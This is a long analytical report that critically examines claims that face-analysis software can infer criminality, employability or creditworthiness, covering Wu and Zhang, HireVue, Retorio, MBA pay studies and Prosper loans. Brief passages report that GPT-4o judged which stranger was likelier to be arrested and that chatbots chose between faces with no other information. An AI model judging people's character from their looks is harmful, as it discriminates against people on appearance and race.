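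The distinction affects who is at risk. If the model relies on facial structure, a passport photograph or street camera image could expose someone who has told no one they are gay. If it relies mostly on how openly gay people present themselves on dating sites, it would mainly identify people who are not hiding, and police who used it on everyone else would be accusing people almost at random.

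## Can a face reveal criminality?

A 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang revived the search for a criminal face. It reported that a neural network could distinguish photographs of convicted men from photographs of other men about 90% of the time. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) republished the paper with a reply to its critics.

"Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images" (2016) used 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. The researchers labelled 1,126 of the men non-criminals. These men's photographs came from the web, and they included waiters, taxi drivers, doctors and professors, about half of them with degrees. The researchers labelled the other 730 men criminals. Public security authorities had published 330 of these photographs as those of wanted suspects, and a city police department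 supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, resized it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the tones.

They then trained four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements of the face. K-nearest neighbours gives a new face the most common label among the faces most similar to it. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. A convolutional neural network works directly from the pixels. The researchers trained each classifier on nine tenths of the photographs and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating until every photograph had been used for testing. The neural network did best, with an accuracy of 89.51 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for labelling every man a non-criminal.

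Wu and Zhang also checked for overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in a small sample. They retrained the classifiers on the same photographs with random labels, and accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke of the method, but it does not rule out confounds. Random labels break every link between the label and the picture, including any link with the picture's source, so accuracy would also have fallen to about chance if the original classifiers had learned only which photographs came from the police.

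### Websites and wanted notices

The pictures of non-criminals all came from the web, and those of criminals all came from the police or wanted notices. Bowyer, King and colleagues point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) that any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly, so the network could have used it as a shortcut.

Wu and Zhang added random noise to the pictures to mask the faint pattern that each camera leaves. At the highest noise level, the network's accuracy fell to 77 per cent. They also ran the simpler classifiers on only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. These classifiers reached 79 to 84 per cent, or 77 to 79 with the heaviest noise. Camera patterns therefore can't explain the whole result, but differences in expression could have contributed to it, because the corners of the mouth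 move when a person's expression changes.

Three measurements differed most between the groups. The criminals' upper lips were more curved, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was narrower, and the inner corners of the eyes were slightly closer together. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a 2017 course, suggests that smiling explains the first two differences, since a smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People usually choose a pleasant picture for a company website, while the pictures on wanted notices are not chosen to flatter the suspect. The case study relies on six sample photographs and some averaged faces, so its explanation is a strong guess, not a demonstration. A smile would not explain the difference in the eyes, but a different distance from the camera might, since that changes the proportions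 of a face in a photograph.

In their reply, Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for smiling and sadness but not for fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed, not as smiling. A network could use a relaxed mouth as easily as a smiling one, so the difference hardly matters. Wu and Zhang also confirmed that most of the non-criminal pictures were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents.

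Critics had also noticed that some of the men wore white collars and others did not. The researchers replied that they had cropped out the clothes before training, but the question led them to apologise for having no information about the men's income or class. They suspected that accuracy would drop if they could compare men of similar status. Hard outdoor work or poor health might show in a poor man's face, and poor men may also be more likely to be convicted.

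### Who counts as a criminal?

Wu and Zhang conceded that taking convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". Privacy International's *Chinese researchers claim AI can spot criminal faces* summarises the objection from criminologists. A conviction depends on decisions by police, prosecutors and courts, any of whom may have ideas about what a criminal looks like. Wu and Zhang's paper also lists 235 violent and 536 non-violent criminals, which adds up to 771 offenders rather than 730, so perhaps some men belong to both groups.

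Bowyer and colleagues think that inferring criminality from faces makes no sense even with perfect records. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he has ever thought of crime, after he has decided to commit one, after he has committed it, while he is in prison and after his release. A developer has to decide which photographs show a criminal. If all five do, the man was born a criminal and his face showed it from the start. If the label begins with the second photograph, deciding to commit a crime must change a face. If it begins with the third or fourth, committing a crime or being convicted of one must do so. The researchers find none of these possibilities believable. They add that laws vary, and that American states disagree about whether using marijuana is a crime.

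The argument is convincing against a program that sorts people into criminals and everyone else. A defender could make a weaker claim, that some men are lastingly more aggressive or impulsive, that this makes them more likely to commit crimes, and that it shows faintly in their faces. On this view, a conviction is a poor measure of the disposition, and the five photographs should all get the same score. This view is coherent, but it needs evidence that such dispositions show in the face, and research on face shape and aggression has found little of it.

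### Mug shots and a press release

A later study reported an even higher accuracy of 97 per cent for a neural network that told "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces. Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew the article in *Retraction Note*, saying they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. They did not mention the experiment's design in the note, though it had worse confounds than the Chinese study.

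Hashemi and Hall's 5,000 faces labelled criminal were mug shots from one American government collection, and their 5,000 others came from five collections of ordinary portraits. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the mug shots were printed photographs digitised with a single model of Kodak camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. The two sets also used different file formats, and only the ordinary portraits were originally in colour. The mug shots also did not establish guilt, because American police take them on arrest. The guide to the collection does not contain the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty". Hashemi and Hall had acknowledged the differences in camera and lighting, but thought these might have helped the network only slightly.

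To see how much such differences could help, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mug shots from the same collection and 1,721 web photographs from a set called Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used an old and simple technique to record the direction of the edges in each part of an image, and trained a support vector machine on the result. It sorted new pictures from the two collections with 95.86 per cent accuracy. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET, whose sitters were very unlikely to have convictions, and it classified 63 per cent of the portraits as criminal.

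They propose that journals reject any such study in which the photos for each label come from a different source. For researchers who still want to look for criminal faces, they suggest comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They also suggest that someone else hold the test pictures, so that the researchers can't keep adjusting their program until it passes.

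In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a doctoral student who had been a New York police officer had built software to predict whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The press release, quoted in Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be* (2020), claimed "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias" and said the software would help police prevent crime. About 1,700 academics signed a letter against publication, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. Springer Nature, the publisher, said it would not publish the paper, which peer reviewers had reportedly rejected, and the university took down the announcement at the researchers' request.

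The letter quoted in VICE's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* said that no system for predicting criminality could be free of racial bias, because the criminal justice data behind it are racist. The signatories didn't need so strong a claim. "No racial bias" may have meant only that the software was about equally accurate for each race, and a program could pass that test and still have learned whom the police tend to arrest.

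### One offender in a hundred

Suppose that the 89.5 per cent were real, and that it applied equally to offenders and to everyone else. Police scan 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are offenders. The software correctly flags 895 of the offenders. It also flags 10.5 per cent of the 99,000 others, which is 10,395 people. The proportion of flagged people who are offenders is

895 / (895 + 10,395) = 0.079

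or about 8 per cent. The other 92 per cent are innocent. For half of the flagged people to be offenders, the software would have to clear about 99.1 per cent of the innocent.

Wu and Zhang did a similar calculation to reassure their critics. They assumed that their network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, and that 0.36 per cent of people are criminals, which they call China's crime rate. A man it flags would then have only a 4.39 per cent chance of being a criminal. The 0.36 per cent is doubtful, because a crime rate usually counts the crimes in a year, and the share of men who have ever committed one would be higher. But many of the flagged men would still not be criminals, and Wu and Zhang give this as one reason for opposing any practical use of their method.

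This is not reassuring, because if police acted on the flags, they would, by the same figures, suspect about 22 innocent men for every criminal.

Both calculations also assume that the software works as well in the street as in the laboratory. A program that has learned to recognise a set of mug shots might flag offenders and everyone else at the same rate. Only one flagged person in a hundred would then be an offender, the same as in the crowd. Raising the cut-off would not help the police if the scores had nothing to do with crime, although Kosinski and Wang showed that it could make predictions of sexual orientation more dangerous.

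### Can people pick out criminals?

People form an impression of whether someone looks criminal without being asked to, and Klatt, Maltby and colleagues (2016) found that they do so even after seeing a face briefly. These impressions are not necessarily accurate, but in 2011 Valla and colleagues at Cornell University reported that groups of volunteers could, in some cases, tell photographs of criminals from photographs of other people. Wu and Zhang cite this study as a predecessor.

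A Cornell study in which volunteers tried to tell criminals from non-criminals in photographs had the same fault as the later machine learning studies. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the criminals' pictures were mug shots and the others showed students on campus, so the volunteers may only have been telling one kind of photograph from another. A 2018 study, also from Cornell, took all its pictures from the same source. Its volunteers still did slightly better than chance, but its author warned against using the results in criminal justice. This fits the meta-analysis by Foo and colleagues, in which judgements of criminality were among the less accurate.

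### Faces in court

If judges and jurors share these impressions, a person's face could affect their punishment. The best-known evidence is *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, a study of 742 murderers in Florida. According to ABA Journal's *Inmates are more likely to get the death penalty*, 208 online volunteers each rated about 100 inmates for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 8, and inmates with lower ratings were more likely to be on death row. One weakness, raised in Scientific American's *Convicts with untrustworthy, aggressive faces more likely to get death penalty*, is that the photographs were taken after sentencing, so the men might have looked less trustworthy because of their time on death row.

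The same link appeared among exonerated men, which counts against the idea that the worst murderers simply look less trustworthy. Wilson told KVPR (2015) that it pointed to a bias independent of any "kernels of truth". The reasoning is good, since an innocent man's face can't reveal a crime he didn't commit, but the researchers had only 37 such photographs, from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

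In a follow-up, Wilson and Rule found the same pattern in a new set of convicted murderers. They also showed volunteers pictures of people with no criminal record, said the people were murderers, and found that apparent trustworthiness affected the sentences the volunteers would have given. Kramer and Gardner tried three times to repeat the Florida result and found little support for it. They concluded that facial trustworthiness has no influence on real sentences for serious crimes, which is a stronger claim than a failure to replicate can justify. Still, the Florida study is now weak evidence about what courts do, and the experiments show only what volunteers do when they have little besides a face to go on.

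Faces don't always affect how volunteers judge guilt. In a pretest for *Can we reduce facial biases?*, 320 people convicted untrustworthy-looking defendants more often. But Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of attractiveness in *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime*, which used five-second clips of men testifying in court instead of still photographs. They paired 60 clips with short descriptions of real robberies, sexual assaults and murders, and 83 volunteers judged how likely each man was to be guilty. Most earlier experiments had compared one attractive face with one unattractive face, so any other difference between the two could have produced the result.

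Their review of real cases, however, found that baby-faced defendants in small claims courts were more likely to win when accused of deliberate wrongdoing and less likely to win when accused of negligence. Prisoners with features typical of African Americans received harsher sentences, whatever their race. *Looking Deathworthy* (Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues, 2005) reported that Black defendants who looked more stereotypically Black were more likely to be sentenced to death.

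The best evidence comes from judges' decisions to jail people before trial. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the mug shot alone accounted for up to half of the variation in these decisions that a model could predict. *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that the mug shot remained highly predictive after they controlled for race, skin colour and demographics.

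### From a biased verdict to a biased label

A small bias in the courts is enough to teach a model to associate a certain kind of face with criminality. Suppose 2,000 men are on trial, half of whom look trustworthy, and 600 of the 1,000 men in each half are guilty. The courts convict 80 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent among the trustworthy-looking men, but 90 per cent of the guilty and 20 per cent of the innocent among the others.

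| | Trustworthy-looking | Untrustworthy-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 600 | 600 |
| Guilty and convicted | 480 | 540 |
| Innocent and convicted | 40 | 80 |
| All convictions | 520 | 620 |

A network trained on the convictions estimates a 62 per cent chance that an untrustworthy-looking man is a criminal, compared with 52 per cent for other men, although the two groups were equally guilty. If police used the network to decide whom to stop, they would arrest more untrustworthy-looking men, and those arrests would supply labels for the next network.

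Wu and Zhang reply that machine learning could instead detect and correct prejudice. They are right, and Ludwig and Mullainathan's work on judges is an example. But Wu and Zhang add the condition that experts make sure the training labels do not depend on the faces of the accused. That requires knowing who is guilty without relying on the decisions of police and courts, which nobody can do for most crimes.

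### What police and border agencies use

There is little public evidence that police or border agencies have bought software that reads criminality from faces, and most of it comes from the sellers. Faception, an Israeli startup, said in 2016 that it had a contract with a homeland security agency. It did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot check what the software was used for or whether it worked.

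The European Union funded a better-documented trial called iBorderCtrl, which ended in 2019. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard in front of a webcam, while software looked for small facial movements supposed to accompany lying. The trial tested lie detection rather than trait inference, but it has the same problem with rare groups, because most travellers are not lying about anything that matters to a border guard.

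Police use facial recognition far more to identify people than to infer criminality. Gikay (2026), responding to a British government consultation, cites a Metropolitan Police report that live facial recognition helped officers arrest more than 900 wanted people in one year. The software compares passers-by with photographs of people the police are already looking for, so these arrests are not evidence that software can tell whether someone is a criminal from their face.

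Facial recognition also makes serious mistakes. *Facing Identity* (Santo, 2024) recounts the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a false match. The police could check whether Williams was the man in the picture, but someone whom a program labels a likely criminal can't be cleared this way, because the prediction may concern a crime that nobody has committed yet.

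The two technologies could still end up in the same cameras. Bowyer and colleagues describe a 2019 camera system from the Chinese company Hikvision that was advertised as able to tell Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, from Han Chinese. They worry that developers could train criminality software on the mug-shot databases that police already use for other kinds of crime prediction. The European Union now restricts some of those kinds of prediction. An officer might not need a specialised product, since GPT-4o has picked which of two strangers was more likely to be arrested for human trafficking.

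## Do face scores tell an employer anything useful?

Employers can test face scores in a way police cannot, because they later see how the people they hired perform. HireVue, an American company that runs video interviews for employers, compared its own scores with job performance and then stopped scoring faces.

### HireVue

In 2019 HireVue's software used an applicant's phone or computer camera to analyse facial movements, word choice and voice, then ranked applicants by an "employability" score. Star Tribune's *Artificial intelligence powerful gatekeeper in hiring* reported that more than 100 employers used it, including Hilton and Unilever, and that universities were coaching students in how to look and speak for it. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said facial expressions made up 10 to 30 per cent of a score and language made up the rest.

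Facial movements are behaviour rather than lasting features, but HireVue said its assessments would reveal "psychological traits" and "cognitive ability". It built each employer's model from data on top performers. If managers chose those top performers, the labels could partly reflect how the managers reacted to people's faces.

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a rights group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. It accused the company of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition. That charge depends partly on what the term means. HireVue may have meant only that it did not identify people, but the commission's definition also covers software that predicts emotion from a face. EPIC's other charge is more relevant to whether the scores worked. It called the algorithms secret and unproven, and objected that applicants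 could not see their scores or learn what had produced them.

*HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 but did not announce this until the following January. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) gives the company's reasons: for most jobs, visual analysis had correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment, and adding it to the analysis of language did not significantly improve the predictions. Faces may still have predicted something on their own, but if people who give lively answers also have lively faces, an employer who already has the answers learns nothing more from the face. The finding deserves some weight because HireVue had been selling the feature, although by then the company may also have been glad of a scientific reason to drop something so unpopular.

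The same announcement publicised an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which had concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. According to an article reposted by Low (2021), whose writer had seen the audit, the audit did not examine facial analysis. HireVue says it removed facial analysis independently of the audit. Fortune (2021) reported that the software still ranked applicants' skills and personalities after the removal, but from their speech and choice of words.

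### A bookshelf in the background

Retorio, a startup in Munich, scored applicants' videos on the Big Five. Its founders told Munich Startup that a short video was enough to recognise important personality traits reliably. Retorio also drafted a letter for employers to send out, *Template external applicant*, which promises an "unbiased assessment" by something like a colleague who is "not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect".

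In 2021 journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested the software by changing how applicants and their videos looked. Inverse reported the results in *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*. When a white actress put on glasses, her conscientiousness score fell, and when she wore a headscarf, her neuroticism score fell sharply. Darkening a video of a Black woman made the software rate her less agreeable and more neurotic. An Asian applicant scored as much more conscientious and much less neurotic with a bookshelf or art behind him than in front of a plain wall. Changes to the sound had little effect.

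The test included too few people to show how often such things would change a hiring decision. It is still better evidence than a comparison of different applicants, because the person's traits stay the same when a bookshelf is added behind them. If the score is meant to measure the person, any change in it is therefore an error.

Retorio replied that these factors count "just like in a normal job interview". Its labels may explain this answer. In another letter, *Template interal Employees*, Retorio tells staff that the software lets the employer see applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". If the labels were recruiters' ratings, the software may have correctly predicted that recruiters think better of a man with books, but then its assessments could not be unbiased.

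An employer quoted by Downes.ca defended such tools by asking whether people are "a better or worse judge of character". Software trained on the judgments of thousands of recruiters should be more consistent than one recruiter, but it would repeat the mistakes those recruiters share.

Retorio also says that its results include only factors within the applicant's control. A bookshelf fits that description, but many women wear a headscarf as a religious duty, and treating it as a matter of choice would trouble most employment lawyers. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, argue that vendors misunderstand race and gender by treating them as things that can be removed from the data. They studied the marketing of Retorio, HireVue and myInterview, not the software, so their paper is evidence about the companies' claims. They also mention that journalists at MIT Technology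 Review got different personality results from myInterview when they took its test in different languages.

### What vendors sell in 2026

The newest interview tools use talking avatars with human-like voices and appearances, which Lau (2026) describes as using language models to respond to each applicant's answers. Field, in *I was interviewed by an AI bot for a job*, names CodeSignal, Humanly and Eightfold among the companies behind such interviews. Other employers use voice alone. Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) describes research led by Chicago Booth, a business school, in which 78 per cent of applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also more likely to turn up for work and to be there after 30 days. Those results favour asking a standard set of spoken questions, but they are not evidence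 for face scores, because a voice interview does not show the applicant's face.

Retorio now lists staff training alongside the screening of video applications. The market has therefore moved towards what applicants say, but most of the algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily confirm that a given product ignores faces. A model that receives the video as well as the words could still respond to an applicant's looks, as chatbots did when Lehr's group asked them to choose between two faces with no other information. A buyer should ask whether the scoring model receives any images of the applicant.

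### Ninety-six thousand graduates

The strongest evidence that a face score could help an employer comes from Guenzel and colleagues' study of business school graduates. They studied faces partly because applicants can cheat on personality tests, and many online guides explain how to pass the popular ones. A photograph is harder to fake, and nearly every professional has one online.

The researchers took LinkedIn photographs of people who had earned a full-time MBA from one of 110 American schools between 2000 and 2023. They scored them with an updated version of Kachur's model, retrained on a sample of 128,453 volunteers. This gave five scores each for 70,593 men and 26,316 women. They then fitted a regression, separately for each sex:

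log(pay) = constant + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₅z₅ + controls

Each z is one of the face scores, in standard deviations, and each β is the difference in pay associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that score. Pay is in logarithms, so a β of 0.01 means a difference of roughly 1 per cent. To summarise the result, the researchers added up β₁z₁ to β₅z₅ for each person, ranked people by the total, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They call a high total a "desirable" personality.

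The gap in predicted pay in the first job after graduation depends on which controls the regression includes. Each row of this table adds controls to those in the rows above it.

| Controls added | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

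Attractiveness and features of the photograph such as blur, glasses, expression, apparent age and signs of editing account for more than half of the men's gap. The last row matters most to an employer, who already knows the school from the CV.

Guenzel and colleagues compare these gaps with others in the same data. The pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women. They also say that the face scores mattered more than attractiveness, but they compare the pay gap between the top and bottom fifths of face scores with the gap for one standard deviation of attractiveness, which was 1.4 per cent among men. In a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the equivalent attractiveness gap for men is about 3.9 per cent, nearly the same as the 4.3 per cent for all five face scores together. For women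 it is about 2 per cent, and the face scores do have a stronger link to pay.

An employer also learns very little about any one graduate from the scores. On their own, they explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in business school rank among men and 1.2 per cent among women. Guenzel and colleagues answer that ordinary predictors of pay also explain little, and that employers use school rank anyway.

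### How solid is the pay gap?

"Desirable" here means whatever went with higher pay in this sample. Extraversion raised a graduate's total when the outcome was pay and lowered it when the outcome was school rank. Because the researchers chose the weights to fit the same people they then ranked, the top fifth would come out ahead even if faces had nothing to do with pay. The size of the gap that chance alone would produce is roughly

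2.8 × s × √(5/n)

where n is the number of people, 5 is the number of face scores and s is the spread in log pay that the controls leave unexplained, about 0.5 here. That gives 1.2 per cent for the men and 1.9 per cent for the women. Chance adds to the real gap only a little, and removing it would lower 4.3 to about 4.1 and 4.7 to about 4.3.

In small groups, chance alone can produce large pay gaps. The researchers repeated the analysis on students from a few leading schools for whom they had grades and test scores, and found gaps of about 22 per cent for 883 men and 16 per cent for 217 women. If pay varied as much in this group as in the main analysis, chance would produce gaps of about 11 per cent for the men and 21 per cent for the women. None of the five scores was significantly related to the women's pay.

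The pay figures are Revelio Labs' estimates, which draw on sources such as visa applications and job advertisements rather than individual contracts. Two people with the same title, office and experience would presumably get about the same figure, however well either of them negotiates or performs. A face score can therefore predict what kind of job a graduate got, but hardly how the graduate's pay compared with that of colleagues in the same job. When the researchers compared people within the same occupation, the men's gap fell to 2.8 per cent and the women's to 4.2 per cent.

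Many of the men had apparently started the job before they posed for the photograph used to predict its pay. Their average age at graduation was 30, but software put their average age in the LinkedIn pictures at 34. A banker can afford a good photographer and haircut, and most people choose a LinkedIn picture that suits their work. This could also help to explain a finding in the 2026 version of the paper, that people earn more when their face scores match the demands of their occupation.

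The largest difference between the top and bottom fifths was in how long people stayed in their first job, at 20 per cent for men and 37 per cent for women. Outdated profiles could cause some of this, because someone who stops updating LinkedIn keeps an old photograph and appears never to leave their job. The control for apparent age should remove part of this distortion, but age estimates from photographs are rough.

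### Older photographs

The best evidence that the scores do not come only from one day's lighting or one camera is a comparison with older pictures. For 273 people, the researchers had both a LinkedIn photograph and one from the school's directory, taken on average eight years earlier and often in black and white. Lines fitted to the two sets of scores had slopes ranging from 0.57 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness.

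Guenzel and colleagues also report that the slopes rise to between 0.93 and 0.96 when they force the lines through zero, but this adds no information. The scores run from 0 to 1 and cluster around 0.5, so a line from zero to the middle of the cluster has a slope close to 1. Two unrelated sets of scores with the same average and spread would give a slope of about 0.95.

Stable face scores may not measure personality, because ancestry and attractiveness also last for eight years, and a habit of tilting the head can too. The graduates in the main sample took no personality test, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. But in slides for a 2025 talk, Guenzel and colleagues compare face scores with questionnaire answers for 544 men and 380 women from leading schools. The correlation averaged 0.166 for men and 0.186 for women, lower than the 0.243 in Kachur's own test.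 By Dunlap's formula, scores with these correlations would rank two people correctly about 55 or 56 per cent of the time.

The scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness also had a correlation of 0.51 among the women but −0.30 among the men. It would be strange if organised women were kinder than average and organised men less kind. The separate networks for men and women may have used different features of the pictures.

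### When employers react to faces

Even a perfectly measured link between faces and pay could arise partly because employers react to faces when they set pay, as judges may when they make decisions. Guenzel and colleagues control for attractiveness, which they estimate with a program, but employers may also react to how competent or trustworthy a face looks. They list other people's reactions as one possible cause of the link and leave the question to other researchers.

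Companies seem to pay chief executives more for looking competent. In *A Corporate Beauty Contest* (2017), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri asked volunteers to judge photographs of chief executives. The volunteers thought chief executives looked more competent than other people, and the executives who looked more competent earned more. The researchers found no evidence that these executives' companies performed better. A program trained to predict executives' pay from their faces would learn the same preference.

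Guenzel and colleagues do not recommend scoring applicants' faces. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they called the method suitable for "wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", but they also wrote in the text of that version that the research is not advocacy. The phrase does not appear in the 2026 abstract. They call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", meaning that it judges a person by the average of people who resemble them. An employer could adjust the software to select equal shares of each race and sex, but it would still reject some white men, for example, because of how their faces differ from those of other white men. The researchers also worry about incentives, since a person who works hard at becoming more organised may look the same afterwards.

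### Choosing the top tenth

Suppose an employer wants the most conscientious of 1,000 job applicants, so it scores their photographs and interviews the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the correlation between the score and conscientiousness is 0.20, slightly higher than Guenzel and colleagues found among the graduates who answered a questionnaire.

In a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fifth of that advantage carries over to the trait:

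0.20 × 1.755 = 0.35

The 100 chosen applicants are on average 0.35 standard deviations more conscientious than the whole group. About 64 of them are above average and about 17 are in the most conscientious tenth, compared with 50 and 10 if the employer had chosen at random. Among the 900 rejected applicants, about 436 are more conscientious than average.

A large employer might accept this, because the score costs almost nothing and a small gain repeated over thousands of hires adds up. But the employer wants good work, and conscientiousness is only one influence on it. If conscientiousness correlated at 0.25 with job performance, and the face score had no other connection with performance, the score's correlation with performance would be

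0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

The 100 chosen would then be about 0.09 standard deviations better at the job than the average applicant, and 53 or 54 of them would be above average. This assumes that the employer knows nothing else about the applicants. HireVue also had applicants' answers to interview questions, and found that adding the face did not significantly improve its predictions. The gain would probably also shrink once applicants knew about the score, since they could hire a photographer or pose in front of a bookshelf.

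## Do face scores tell a lender anything useful?

The best evidence for the claim that trustworthy-looking people are more trustworthy comes from lending, where lenders eventually learn who repaid. In *Trust and Credit*, Duarte, Siegel and Young (2012) studied Prosper, an American website where people lend money to strangers. They found that borrowers who looked trustworthy were more likely to get a loan and less likely to default on it.

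### Strangers' ratings and unpaid loans

A borrower on Prosper posted the amount she wanted and the highest interest rate she would pay. Lenders bid in units of 50 dollars, and if the bids covered the amount, she got an unsecured three-year loan. Lenders saw a summary of her finances and anything she had written about herself. More than 60 per cent of borrowers also posted at least one photograph.

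In an April 2009 draft, Duarte and colleagues describe a random sample of requests and loans from May 2006 to January 2008. Keeping only those with a person in the picture left 6,821 requests and 3,291 loans. Twenty-five American workers on Mechanical Turk, who knew nothing about the borrowers' finances, rated the person in each photograph from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and attractiveness and estimated the chance that the person would repay 100 dollars. The researchers combined the trustworthiness and repayment answers into an index and classed roughly the top third of requests as trustworthy-looking.

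With finances and other details held equal, trustworthy-looking borrowers received about five more bids than less trustworthy-looking ones, when the average request received 21. Their chance of getting the loan was about one percentage point higher, when only 11 per cent of all requests succeeded. The researchers calculate that a trustworthy-looking borrower could offer 1.82 percentage points less interest than a less trustworthy-looking one and have the same chance of getting the loan.

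About 23 per cent of the loans defaulted, which Prosper defined as falling more than four months behind. The researchers used a Cox model to estimate how borrowers' characteristics changed the chance that a loan still in good standing would default in the next month. That chance was 33 per cent lower for trustworthy-looking borrowers than for others, and still 26.5 per cent lower after the researchers allowed for attractiveness, sex, race, age, weight, credit record, income and features of the loan.

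The 33 per cent gap implies that roughly 18 per cent of the trustworthy-looking borrowers defaulted, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, someone who knew only which group each belonged to, and guessed at random when both were in the same group, would pick the defaulter about 55 per cent of the time. Bonnefon's group reported the same accuracy in trust games. The lending evidence is much firmer because it comes from thousands of borrowers with real debts, but the effect is about as small.

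### What else the photographs showed

The borrowers chose their own pictures. More than a third of the requests included a photograph showing a child, and about one in six showed a couple. The workers rated "this person/these people", so a high score could reflect a happy family as much as a face.

Two workers per photograph also recorded sex, race, rough age and weight, but nobody recorded clothes, setting or picture quality. Duarte and colleagues say they cannot tell which aspects of appearance are informative. They suggest that people with "a lot to lose" may show it in how they dress. They also mention a possible biological link, citing Carré and McCormick's hockey study, which looks weaker now than it did in 2009.

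In their analysis of credit grades, which run from 1 (best) to 7, the trustworthiness ratings alone explained between 1 and 1.7 per cent of the variation. Adding other traits visible in the photographs (attractiveness, race, sex, age and weight) raised this to between 5 and 5.7 per cent, and adding the borrowers' finances, income and education raised it to 34 per cent. The gap in grade between trustworthy-looking and other borrowers shrank from 0.41 to 0.13.

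Statistical controls can adjust only for what was recorded, and Prosper's records were incomplete. A third of the loans had no income information, and almost as many had no employment information. The researchers used borrowers' stated occupations to guess whether they had degrees. If a good suit or a tidy kitchen suggests a steady salary, the photograph would help predict default on Prosper simply because the salary was missing from the records. A bank that checks payslips would already have that information.

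The draft's model of default also leaves out the interest rate. Trustworthy-looking borrowers may have paid less interest, which would have made their loans easier to repay. The omission probably matters little, since a rate 1.82 points lower would have cut the monthly payment on the average loan by only about six dollars.

One bias may instead make the measured link between looks and default weaker than the true one. Lenders may have funded untrustworthy-looking borrowers only when something else reassured them, such as a convincing written statement. Those borrowers would then have been better risks than they appeared from their files.

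### Other lending studies

Studies of other borrowers have not settled whether appearance predicts repayment. *Love & Loans* (Ravina, 2025), which also used Prosper data, found that beautiful applicants were 1.54 per cent more likely to get a loan but defaulted more often. Ravina takes this as a sign that lenders simply favour beauty. In Duarte and colleagues' data, the most attractive borrowers defaulted slightly less often. Ravina's 2008 version found no effect of perceived trustworthiness on funding, which Duarte and colleagues attribute to her small sample of 762 requests and 161 loans. None of those loans had defaulted, so she counted any that were a month late instead.

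*Beauty, weight, and skin color in charitable giving* (Jenq, Pan and Theseira, 2015) examines 6,977 loans on Kiva, where people lend without interest to small businesses, mostly in poorer countries. Research assistants judged honesty by guessing whether each borrower would return a lost wallet. Borrowers who looked honest or creditworthy got their funding sooner, but their looks were unrelated to whether they repaid.

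This is weaker evidence against Duarte and colleagues than it seems. Only about 125 of the Kiva loans (1.8 per cent) defaulted, and the local organisations that handled the loans could cover a borrower's default themselves. Only four people rated each photograph, and their averaged trustworthiness ratings had an alpha of 0.56. With 25 raters who agreed to the same extent, the alpha would have been about 0.89.

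In *What's in a Picture?*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) found that loan requests on Prosper that pictured Black people were 25 to 35 per cent less likely to be funded than requests from white people with similar credit profiles. Black borrowers paid higher interest on average but defaulted more often, so lenders earned less on loans to them. A network trained on these defaults could improve its predictions by recognising race. The higher interest that lenders charged might have caused some of those defaults.

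Comparisons of photographs also leave out everyone who did not post one. McAlvanah points out in *Discussion of What's in a Picture?* that borrowers choose whether to post a picture, so those with and without pictures may differ in other ways. Gonzalez and Loureiro (2014) add in *When can a photo increase credit?* that beauty does not always help a borrower, because its effect depends on gender and on how old the person looks.

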